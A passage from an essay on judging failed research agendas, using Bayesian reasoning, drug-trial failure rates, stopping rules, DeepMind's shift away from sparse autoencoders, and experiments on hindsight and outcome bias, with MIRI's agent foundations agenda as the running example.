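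A partial result is evidence that an agenda was sound only if a sound agenda would have been more likely to produce it than an unsound one. Able mathematicians who spend ten years on a set of problems will probably prove some theorems even if the agenda is unsound, so these particular theorems support the agenda only if they would have been surprising had the main aim been out of reach.

Even a partial result that passes this test can mislead. In the fifth century BC, Hippocrates of Chios showed how to use a ruler and compass to construct straight-sided figures with the same area as certain lunes, which are crescents bounded by circular arcs. His result showed that curved edges were not always an obstacle, which gave geometers some reason to hope that they could also square the circle, but that turned out to be impossible.

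If a partial result counts in an agenda's favour, its absence would have counted against the agenda. *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026), which is about experiments on theories of consciousness, derives from probability theory that if an idea makes a favourable result more probable, some other possible result must be evidence against the idea. Logical induction can therefore support agent foundations only if finding nothing about logical uncertainty would have counted against MIRI's agenda.

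### How often does well-founded research fail?

To do this calculation for a real agenda, you need to know how often well-founded attempts fail. There are no good figures for research agendas, but there are for drugs. Companies test a candidate drug on people in three phases, and then a regulator decides whether to approve it. The candidate has usually done well in the laboratory and in animals before the first phase, so its developers have some reason to expect it to work.

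About nine in ten drug candidates fail anyway. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected failure rates from 25 publications and found an average of 90.8% for the 2010s. The average was 89.7% in the 1960s and fell to 79.5% in the 1980s before it rose again. Several of its authors belong to organisations that campaign against animal testing or develop alternatives to it, but an independent estimate of the failure rate is no lower. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, published by a company that sells data on drug development, puts the chance of approval at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023. In that decade, 47% of candidates passed the first phase, 28% of those that reached the second phase passed it, and 55% of those that reached the third passed it. Regulators approved 92% of the drugs that companies submitted.

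Roland (2026) reports the most recent figures in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*. Success rates across the industry did not change from the previous year. Small companies that used AI got 75% of their candidates through the first phase, well above the rate for comparable companies, but did no better in the second phase, though the sample was small.

Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of the failures to biological causes, such as a drug that doesn't work or isn't safe, and 23.5% to commercial, strategic and other reasons, including some that companies did not disclose. The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because some drugs failed for more than one reason.

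The 91% failure rate applies to drugs that were reasonable to try, but many of them could never have worked and so were unsound in the calculation's sense, however promising they looked. Of every 100 candidates that enter trials, about 9 succeed, 70 fail for biological reasons and 21 fail for other reasons. If all 21 would otherwise have worked, then 30 of the 100 were sound, and 70% of those failed. Using that 70% failure rate for sound candidates and the same 1% chance of success for unsound ones, Bayes' rule gives a rise in the probability of unsoundness from 50% to about 59% after a failure.

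But the assumption that all 21 would have worked is generous. If fewer would have, failure is stronger evidence of unsoundness. On the other hand, some of the 70 biological failures may have been good drugs given at the wrong dose or to the wrong patients.

These rates apply only roughly to theoretical research. Thousands of drug candidates have gone through the same three phases towards the same kind of approval, whereas research agendas are few and have little in common. A trial can also show that a drug does not work, but theorists who fail usually just keep looking without finding the theory. If anything, nine in ten may be too low a failure rate for an agenda that tries to found a new field. According to *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, drugs fail most often when they act on the body in a new way or when the disease is poorly understood, as Alzheimer's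 is.

Mathematical conjectures are closer to agent foundations than drugs are. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study of how long the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia stayed open. Their half-life was 117 years, which means that about 0.6% of those still open were resolved each year. If sound theoretical agendas succeed at that rate, ten years without success lower the probability that an agenda is sound from 50% to about 49%, and twenty years lower it to 47%.

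That rate may be too slow for an agenda because, as Bergal points out, some conjectures may be famous for being especially hard. It may also be too fast, since people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. And a conjecture is a single precise question, which mathematicians can settle by disproving it, whereas an agenda's main aim may be vague and need answers to many questions.

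The rate at which problems get solved may also be changing. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, with varying amounts of human help, solved over half the problems in a test called First Proof, and likens this to finishing graduate school. If machines speed up mathematics, we will have more reason to doubt a theoretical problem that stays open for the next ten years than one that stayed open for the last ten.

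### Blaming the idea or the circumstances

The French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) argued that experiments do not straightforwardly refute hypotheses (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pierre Duhem*). To get a prediction from a hypothesis, you need other assumptions, such as that your instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but you can't tell which by logic alone.

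The success of a research agenda depends on its core idea, that the method can reach the target. It also depends on auxiliary assumptions: that the researchers will have enough able people, time and money, and that they will do the work well. If the agenda fails, any of these may have been false. Soares faced this uncertainty in 2020 over MIRI's confidential programme.

Drug researchers are having the same argument. In a letter about *Need for NAMs*, Groenen objected that a failure may show up in the biology without having a biological cause. For instance, a drug may fail to help patients because its developers chose the wrong disease to treat. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) reply in *Six decades of evidence* that they counted the reasons reported in the original studies and did not claim to find the ultimate causes. They also discuss AstraZeneca, a drug company whose success rate rose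 from 4% to 19% after it changed its methods, including how it chose biological targets and patients. The company may have started with better ideas, as well as making fewer bad decisions that ruined good drugs.

People who end a project often blame circumstances. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 367 trials that German and Californian university hospitals ended early. The hospitals gave a scientific reason for 22% of the trials and a non-scientific reason, most often a shortage of patients, for 66%. A trial is only one experiment on a drug, so these figures don't contradict the finding that most drugs fail for biological reasons.

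The stated reason for stopping may be incomplete, though. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) classified 28,561 trials that had stopped early. About 37% had stopped for lack of patients, 8% because of poor results and 3% over safety. They checked whether genetic evidence linked the drug's target to the disease. This evidence was weaker than usual both for trials with poor results and for trials with too few patients, but not for trials that stopped because of COVID-19. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues suggest that some sponsors had lost confidence in the drug, whatever reason they gave. Similarly, when an agenda runs out of money, its funders may have had doubts about the idea.

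Bayes' rule also lets us work out how much a failed prediction counts against each of the assumptions behind it. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applies it to a puzzle about the Moon, which seemed to be slowly speeding up in its orbit. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory of gravity explained the effect, and astronomers took this as a triumph for the theory. Then Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. Almost all astronomers kept Newton's theory and instead gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. If the Earth turns more slowly, the days get longer and the Moon seems to go faster.

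Dorling estimates that a typical astronomer beforehand would have given Newton's theory a probability of 90% and the assumption about the Earth's rotation a probability of 60%. If the two are independent, we can weight each of the four possible combinations by how well it fits the observations. If Newton is right and the influences are negligible, the observations are impossible, so the weight is 0. If the influences are not negligible, the observations fit equally well whether Newton is right or wrong, so both combinations get a weight of 1. If Newton is wrong and the influences are negligible, the weight is 1/50, because Dorling thinks that astronomers gave only about one-fiftieth of their probability for rival theories to ones that would produce such an effect.

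| Newton's theory | Influences on the Earth's rotation | Probability before | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | negligible | 54% | 0 | 0% |
| right | not negligible | 36% | 1 | 89.7% |
| wrong | negligible | 6% | 1/50 | 0.3% |
| wrong | not negligible | 4% | 1 | 10.0% |

The last column is each probability times its weight, divided by the sum of those products. The probability of Newton's theory falls only from 90% to 89.7%, while the probability that the influences are negligible falls from 60% to 0.3%.

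Newton's theory survived because its rivals were just as bad at explaining the Moon, not because it started out more probable than the auxiliary assumption. Even if the theory starts at 60% and the assumption at 90%, the theory falls only to 56%, while the assumption falls to about 7%. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Living standards rose, as most rival theories expected, so Marx's theory became much less probable.

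Dorling's figures are, as he says, guesses about how astronomers would have bet. When he tried other figures, confidence in the auxiliary assumption still fell much more than confidence in the theory, but how far confidence in the theory fell varied. If astronomers had been 99% sure of the auxiliary assumption, their confidence in Newton's theory would have fallen from 90% to 75%.

A failed agenda is more like Marx's theory than Newton's, because the rival to its core idea is that the method can't reach the target, which would explain the failure perfectly. With Dorling's starting figures, the core idea has a probability of 90%, and the people, time and money have a 60% chance of being adequate. If the agenda succeeds only if the idea is right and the resources are adequate, a failure lowers the probability of the idea to 78% and the probability that the resources were adequate to 13%. The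 failure still counts mostly against the resources, but the idea loses much more probability than Newton's theory did.

If you begin with an even chance that the idea is right, failure raises the probability that it was wrong to 53% if you gave the resources a 10% chance of being adequate, and to 83% if you gave them an 80% chance. These figures almost match the earlier ones for agendas with a 10% and an 80% chance of success, because a sound agenda's chance of success is the chance that its circumstances allow it to succeed.

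The excuse that an agenda had too few people or too little time is only as good as the reasons there were beforehand to doubt that they would be enough. It is less plausible from a founder who said at the start that five people and ten years would be plenty, and who says only afterwards that the job needed fifty people. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) makes a similar point about science in general. It judges a theory and its auxiliary assumptions together as a single model, which becomes less plausible when someone adds an assumption just to rescue it.

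These calculations don't show whether people were unreasonable to believe something that turned out to be false. On Dorling's figures, astronomers at first thought it somewhat more likely than not that tidal friction and similar effects were negligible, and ended up almost sure that they weren't. To show that the astronomers had been careless, you would need to find something they already knew about the tides and had ignored.

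## Can an agenda that will probably fail be worth pursuing?

An agenda that will probably fail can still be worth pursuing if success would be valuable enough and the attempt takes few enough resources. The usual way to weigh these is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Open Philanthropy, a large funder that has supported MIRI and now calls itself Coefficient Giving, compares two $1 million grants in its 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each prevents 500 deaths on average, so Open Philanthropy counts them as equally promising.

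Holden Karnofsky, the funder's co-founder, writes in the essay that the funder will support work that is more than 90% likely to fail, and that he suspects much of the best philanthropy fails. In a talk that Open Philanthropy (2017) transcribed, he imagines ten big bets, of which nine fail "miserably and even comically" and the tenth makes up for them. One of his historical examples is the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for research on farming in poor countries. Many people credit that research with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Another is Katharine McCormick, who by one account was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

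These examples don't tell us how many similar projects failed. Karnofsky grants this, but replies that he did not choose from a huge number of cases, since each donor was already among the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. That helps a little, but we still don't know how many projects fail for each one that succeeds. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposes a study to count them, and its author offered $1,500 to get it done.

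Funding many long shots makes the overall result more predictable, but it doesn't improve the odds of any one of them, and each still has to be worth its cost. If you fund ten independent agendas that each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that they all fail. If you fund fifty, that chance is about 0.5%.

### Three objections

Nobody can measure the chance of success of a project unlike any before it. If the risky grant really had a 1% chance, it would prevent 50 deaths on average, not 500. Choosing between projects makes such errors worse. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 10 have a 10% chance of success and 90 have a 1% chance, and its advisers mistake one in five of each kind for the other. They will estimate a 10% chance for 26 proposals, but only 8 of these have one. The average chance of success among the 26 is just under 4%, so the advisers overestimate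 it by a factor of more than two.

Open Philanthropy asks how important a problem is, how few others are working on it and how tractable it looks, and it relies on people who know the subject deeply. It also considers how much good a project would do if it achieved all its goals, and how much harm it would do if it were misguided. It does not claim to know exact probabilities. This approach should improve the choice of projects, but imagining a very good outcome is not evidence that it is likely.

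The argument also seems to excuse any failure. Someone who predicts that their project will probably fail can claim to have been right when it does. Karnofsky answers that we can tell a reasonable long shot from arrogance by how people behave. He says they should admit their doubts, study the case against their ideas, and not deceive or coerce anyone. Others can check these things without waiting for the outcome. But they can't check everything, because Open Philanthropy, according to Karnofsky, does not expect to be able to justify its decisions fully in writing.

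A long record of bets is a better safeguard. If someone gives each of fifty independent projects a 10% chance of success and all fifty fail, the estimates were probably too high, because if they were right, all fifty would fail only about once in 200 times. We can't test an estimate this way with a single failed agenda.

Finally, the money and talent have other uses, so a positive expected value is not enough. Open Philanthropy partly deals with this by looking for neglected work, since a funder adds little by funding what others would have funded anyway. But Karnofsky warns that other funders may have had good reasons to turn an idea down.

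### The right to stop

So far we have treated a project as a single bet, but researchers can usually stop partway. Suppose success is worth 100, and the problem has a 10% chance of being tractable. A first stage costs 2 and reveals whether it is. A second stage costs 8 and succeeds 60% of the time if the problem is tractable, but always fails if it isn't.

| Outcome | Probability | Gain or loss if you commit to both stages | Gain or loss if you stop after bad news |
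|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is not tractable | 90% | −10 | −2 |
| It is tractable, but the second stage fails | 4% | −10 | −10 |
| The project succeeds | 6% | +90 | +90 |
| Expected value | | −4 | +3.2 |

The project is worth starting if you can stop after bad news from the first stage, but not if you must commit to both stages in advance. This is true even though you will abandon the project nine times in ten if you can stop. The chance of success is 6% either way, but being able to stop saves you 8 whenever the first stage brings bad news.

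The right to stop also makes it less important to know the odds exactly. A project committed to both stages needs at least a 17% chance that the problem is tractable to break even, but about 4% is enough if the funder can stop after the first stage. A funder who estimates the chance at 10% when it is really just under 4%, like the one with the mistaken advisers, would lose heavily by committing to both stages but roughly break even by funding one stage at a time.

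Research results are seldom this clear. Suppose the first stage gives the wrong answer one time in five, whether or not the problem is tractable. You will sometimes pay for the second stage of an intractable project and sometimes give up on a tractable one, and the expected value falls from 3.2 to about 0.7. The project is still worth starting if you have no better use for the money. But even with perfect information, you would spend 2.8 on average for an expected return of 6, so a rival project that returns three times its cost would be a better use of the money.

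It can therefore be right to stop an agenda that was worth starting, or to finish one that wasn't. For example, a project that costs 103 for a 60% chance of winning 100 is a bad bet. But if somebody has already spent 95 on it, they should carry on, because spending the remaining 8 brings an expected return of 60.

### Keeping some people on the less promising approach

Whether an agenda deserves support also depends on what other researchers are doing. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and they still have not found the structure.

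Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods will work, and that each extra person on a method helps less than the one before. In one version of his model, a method with n people succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance it would have with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. Suppose there are 30 chemists, k is 0.1, and p is 60% for using X-rays and 30% for building models. If everyone uses X-rays, the chance of finding the structure is 57%. If 18 use X-rays and 12 build models, it is 71%. The thirtieth chemist on X-rays adds only 0.3 percentage points, while the first to build models adds nearly 3.

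The argument does not justify every unpopular approach. With these numbers, if p for models were below 3%, all 30 chemists should use X-rays. In a field of 60, that threshold would be much lower, because the X-ray work would be more crowded. So two people can agree that an approach is inferior but disagree about whether anyone should work on it, because one thinks it is slightly inferior and the other thinks it is nearly hopeless.

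Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. In that case a lone dissenter wastes their time, and a funder should support a whole group or nobody.

Kitcher's historical examples include the theory that the continents move. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that moving them would take impossibly large forces, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the idea, which turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley also held out for the phlogiston theory of burning, which was wrong. Kitcher thinks chemistry was no worse off because Priestley persisted. It can be good policy to keep a few people working on each theory that looks unlikely, even though most of these theories will fail.

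Researchers can pursue a theory without believing that it is the most likely to be true. Philosophers distinguish whether a theory is worth pursuing from whether it is worth believing. Kitcher adds that someone who cares only about having true beliefs has no reason to pursue the weaker theory, but someone who wants the whole community to succeed does.

Selfish chemists might also divide the work if each wants a prize and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With the numbers above, some would leave the crowded X-ray method until 24 were working on X-rays and 6 on models. The community would then have a 68% chance of success, which is higher than when all of them chose the method with the best prospects.

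All this assumes that the chemists roughly know the odds and can recognise a correct answer when they see one. The second assumption is more plausible when the goal is a molecule than when it is a theory of ideal agents.

### Failing to stop

The right to stop is valuable only if people use it. In the two-stage example, a team that would carry on after bad news more than 44% of the time should not begin. Whether an agenda is worth pursuing therefore depends partly on whether its researchers and funders will give it up when they should.

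Staw (1981) describes the traditional economic rule that people should go ahead with a project when its future benefits exceed its future costs, and ignore sunk costs, which are past losses that will not recur. People who want to recover sunk costs, or to seem rational, may put more money into a failing project. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) tested how responsibility for a bad investment affects how much more people invest. He had 240 business students make investment decisions for an imaginary company. Some were responsible for the company's first investment and others were not. Some learned that the investment had done well, and others that it had done badly. They then decided how much more to invest. Those who were responsible for a bad investment invested the most.

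Attempts to repeat this result have had limited success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in more promising projects. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, also lists a 2022 attempt with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. We should therefore not assume that a team continued for years because its leaders were protecting their earlier decision. They may have continued because the project still looked promising, and we can learn which only from the record of the particular case.

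### A recent decision to stop

In 2025 a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside language models stopped prioritising sparse autoencoders, one of its main research directions, and published its reasons. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each item will stand for a concept that people can recognise. According to an earlier progress update, the team's two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science.

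Nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare the dictionary with. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They chose to test the detection of harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the detector's training examples. They expected a detector that used only a few dictionary items to pick up the real concept and ignore accidental patterns in those examples. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple detector that takes little compute and is trained directly on the model's numbers.

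The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single dictionary item could not fit its training examples. One that used about 20 items could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests, where the team had expected it to do better. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders did help the team discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed this accidental clue. Doing so probably helped the linear probe too, and so made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

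*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) also found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and another member of the DeepMind team worked on both. But *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the researchers had "really wanted SAEs to win", so they were not looking for a reason to give up.

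Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and that researchers were probably investing too much in them. They did not conclude that autoencoders were useless or that everyone should stop working on them, and they said they might return to them if somebody made progress on the main problems. They also did not call the original bet a mistake. They thought the large investment made most sense while people could hope for a transformation, and that this hope had faded.

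Marks, a researcher who commented on the post, objected that the test did not measure what the team thought it did, because even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts might not produce a better detector of harmful requests. A member of the team replied that they had based their decision to stop on several failed applications and on known defects of autoencoders, not on this test alone. That is a good defence of the decision, but Marks's point makes it harder to say what was wrong with the idea. Smith and colleagues had themselves become unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should have produced a better detector.

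Later evidence has been more direct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on artificial data with known features, in which three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features. This supports the decision to stop, but it came too late to count against the original decision to pursue the agenda.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Smith and colleagues found it "unexpectedly hard" to work out how much a success or failure on one task should change their minds. Setting a stopping rule makes researchers answer that question before they know the result, when they have less reason to choose a convenient answer. The rule also lets outsiders check whether researchers really had the option to stop, which made the project worth starting.

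We can calculate such a rule for an agenda that continues without success. Suppose, as before, that a sound agenda succeeds at a rate of 5% a year, an unsound one never does, and yours has a 50% chance of being sound at the start. If success is worth 100, the first year's work is worth about 2.5. If each year costs 1.5, you should start, and you should stop once the chance that the agenda is sound falls below 30%, which takes about 17 years without success. If the same people could do other work, and giving that up raises the cost of each year to 2, you should stop after about 8 years. A better alternative can therefore make it right to stop even if the agenda is going as you expected.

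There is some evidence that planning ahead helps people abandon a failing course. Doerflinger (2017) reports three experiments, two of them based on poker, in which participants who planned to stop and think at a critical point were less likely to persist. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, found that people also abandoned losing projects more readily when a bad outcome was less threatening to them. The study's results on accountability look less secure, since FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a failed attempt to repeat them.

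A rigid rule about when to stop can end good work too early, as it would have if du Toit had promised to stop when physicists calculated that the continents could not move. Setting a date for a serious review, with a list of the results that would count for and against continuing, reduces this risk, but the list must be specific. The 2014 promise to make later work on AI safety easier was too vague for MIRI to use in deciding when to stop. MIRI could have checked a condition such as "Review the agenda if nobody has a general method for counterfactuals within five years."

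## How does knowing the outcome distort judgement?

People usually judge a research agenda after it has ended, when they already know the result. That knowledge can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is overestimating how predictable an outcome was once you know it. Outcome bias is rating the quality of a decision by its result when the result adds no information about the decision. Suppose a funder supports an agenda with a 10% chance of success, and it fails. You show hindsight bias if you now think anyone could have seen that it had no chance. You show outcome bias if you accept the 10% figure but think less of the funder's reasoning than you would have if the agenda had succeeded.

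### The same decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey tested for outcome bias by describing the same decision with different outcomes. In their first experiment, 20 students rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. Each student rated this decision once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one, with other cases in between. Across all the matched pairs, students rated the decision higher after a success 44% of the time and higher after a failure 9% of the time. Seven of the eight students they asked said that outcomes should not affect the ratings, but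 those seven showed the bias too.

A student might have suspected that the doctor knew more than the description mentioned. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment, in which 40 people rated decisions about simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one, a man could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. Baron and Hershey told participants that a fair roulette wheel would settle the result and that the man knew nothing they didn't. Participants still rated his decision to gamble much higher if he won.

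*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 online participants, each of whom read only one ending. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance.

| Decision | Study | Scale | Average rating after a good result | Average rating after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor chooses heart surgery | Baron and Hershey | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
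| Doctor chooses heart surgery | Aiyer and colleagues | −3 to 3 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | Aiyer and colleagues | −3 to 3 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Man gambles on $300 | Baron and Hershey | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |

In the repeat study, the gap was 1.1 standard deviations for the doctor and 0.77 for the patient, where the standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary. Psychologists usually call a gap of 0.8 large. But every participant read about either a success or a failure, so we can't tell whether failure made people too harsh or success made them too generous. Participants also tended to think they should take the outcome into account. Only 44 said they should not, and even they showed a gap of 0.64. Most participants were therefore following a rule they believed in, and whether they were wrong depends on how well justified that rule is.

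Judging a choice by its outcome can favour the worse choice, as one of the original experiments shows. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both, and that each of them would win $20 for a red card. One deck was ordinary and the other contained an unknown proportion of red cards. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. The classmate who lost twice had therefore made the better second choice. But after two losses, 12 students became less willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 3 became more willing. After two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

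### What people think they would have predicted

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes three experiments on hindsight bias. In the first, students in Israel read a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They gave probabilities for four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some accounts left out the result, while others reported one of the four outcomes, not always the true one. Students who read no result gave a British victory a probability of 34%, and those who read that the British won gave it 57%. A false report of a Gurkha victory raised the probability of that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using two historical events and two cases from psychotherapy. The probability of the reported outcome rose in all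 of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

It is sometimes right to raise a probability after the event. Fischhoff imagines someone who already knows of four wars like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. News of another Gurkha victory should raise that person's estimate for the next such war above 50%. The mistake is to think you would have given the higher figure before the news. In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome. The guessers who knew the outcome gave figures 8.7 points higher than the guessers who didn't.

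People also misremember predictions they actually made. In a study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, people estimated the probabilities of various events, such as a meeting with Mao, just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

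By 2012 hindsight bias had featured in more than 800 papers, but attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't, with a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a second failed attempt, from 2024, but its description is so similar to the Brazilian study that both may come from the same data. The bias is probably real, but we should not assume it is as large as 10 percentage points.

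Hindsight bias may partly be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people estimated quantities and then learned some of the true values. Afterwards they remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been, but they also made better estimates for new items. If learning does contribute to the bias, learning a great deal about AI since 2013 may make it hard to recall what was reasonable to believe then.

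### Judging a failed agenda

Most of this evidence is about wars, operations and gambles. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, studied judgements about science. Their participants read descriptions of experiments. Those who were also told the results found them less surprising, and thought a repeat more likely to give the same results, than those who only considered them as possible results. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues repeated this with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Slovic and Fischhoff worried about observers who call a study's results highly predictable and conclude that the study was unnecessary. Critics can say much the same of a failed agenda. But predicting the result of one experiment is a much smaller task than judging whether ten years of research are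 worth starting, so we can only infer how these biases affect the judgement of an agenda.

Most obviously, knowing that an agenda failed makes the failure seem more foreseeable than it was. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people that something had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If learning of a failure had the same effect, an agenda that really had a 10% chance of success would seem to have had about 5%. The true effect is probably smaller, because such an agenda was likely to fail, and Fischhoff found that reports of likely outcomes changed people's estimates less. The smallest change he found would lower the 10% to about 8.5%.

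Hindsight bias should have a larger effect on how we judge long shots that succeed. Students who didn't know how a near-riot in Atlanta had ended gave one possible outcome an 11% chance, while those who had read that it happened gave it 31%. People who look back at a few surprising successes in this way may believe that a sensible funder could have picked them in advance, and that the funders who backed the failures chose badly.

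Knowing the outcome can also make early critics seem wiser than their reasons justified. Fischhoff's students rated how much each fact in the account of the war had mattered, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read that the British won gave it 5.8, and those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.1. A critic's remark can likewise seem more important once the agenda it criticised has failed. The readers who criticised agent foundations in 2014 can all now point to its failure, but that failure doesn't confirm all their objections. For example, the agenda progressed too slowly to meet MIRI's deadline, but this doesn't show that Friedenbach was right about El Dorado.

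Finally, people forget how the alternatives looked at the time. In the gambling experiment, participants rated the reasoning of the man who took the certain $200 at 15.1 on average if the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, Soares's doubts in 2014 about experimenting on the AI systems of the day are easy to dismiss now that we know how far machine learning has come. If it had stalled, the same doubts would look shrewd. Fischhoff suggests that people who know an ending may reason backwards from it, and compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where you could have got lost on the way in.

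### The case for judging by outcomes

One possible defence of judging by results is that outsiders can check nothing else. Hershey and Baron asked when such judgement is right in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992). In their 1988 paper, they accepted outcomes as a clue to what a decision-maker knew. They considered outcomes most useful when the decision-maker knows a lot that the evaluator doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. For example, a surgeon whose patient has died can claim that all the signs were good, and the evaluator can't check the claim. If careless surgeons lose more patients than careful ones, the death is evidence of carelessness that the evaluator should consider.

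Outsiders often judge research knowing its outcome but little about the work behind it. Many can't follow the mathematics, and they rarely know which ideas a team tried and dropped or how confident its members were in private. MIRI's 2017 programme was confidential, so its disappointing result is a large part of what outsiders know about it.

But failure is weak evidence of poor reasoning if well-reasoned attempts usually fail too, just as it is weak evidence of an unsound agenda if sound ones usually fail. Suppose that 80% of surgeons are careful, and that careful surgeons lose 8% of their patients in a certain operation while careless ones lose 30%. If you know only that one patient died, the probability that the surgeon was careful falls from 80% to 52%. Now suppose that 80% of research teams choose their agendas carefully, and that carefully chosen agendas fail 90% of the time while carelessly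 chosen ones fail 98% of the time. One failure lowers the probability that a team chose carefully only from 80% to 79%.

Failure is more informative in routine research, where careful work usually succeeds, and a series of failures is more informative than a single one. With the same figures, if a funder backs 20 independent agendas and all of them fail, the chance that the funder chooses carefully is only 42%. So an outsider can reasonably judge routine research or a funder's long record by results, but not an individual long shot.

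There is also a practical argument for judging by outcomes. Baron and Hershey note that punishing people more severely for worse consequences may set a clearer precedent for others. Similarly, a funder who rewards only results does not need to inspect anyone's reasoning, and researchers have a reason to make good use of what they privately know. But rewarding only results discourages long shots. A researcher might have to choose between a 90% chance of a result worth 1 and a 10% chance of a result worth 20. The second project is worth more than twice as much on average, but a researcher whose career depends on succeeding will choose the first. The funder could make the reward for the second 20 times as large, but few people can get through nine failures while they wait for it.

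Evaluators who have judged the reasoning behind agent foundations from the public documents of 2014, and are confident in their judgement, should not rate it lower because the agenda failed. If they aren't sure they understood the documents, they may learn a little more from the failure, though very little if the agenda was unlikely to succeed anyway.

### What reduces the biases

Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helps. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the effect of knowing the outcome from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Later experimenters told people about hindsight bias and how to avoid it, but this did not appreciably reduce the bias.

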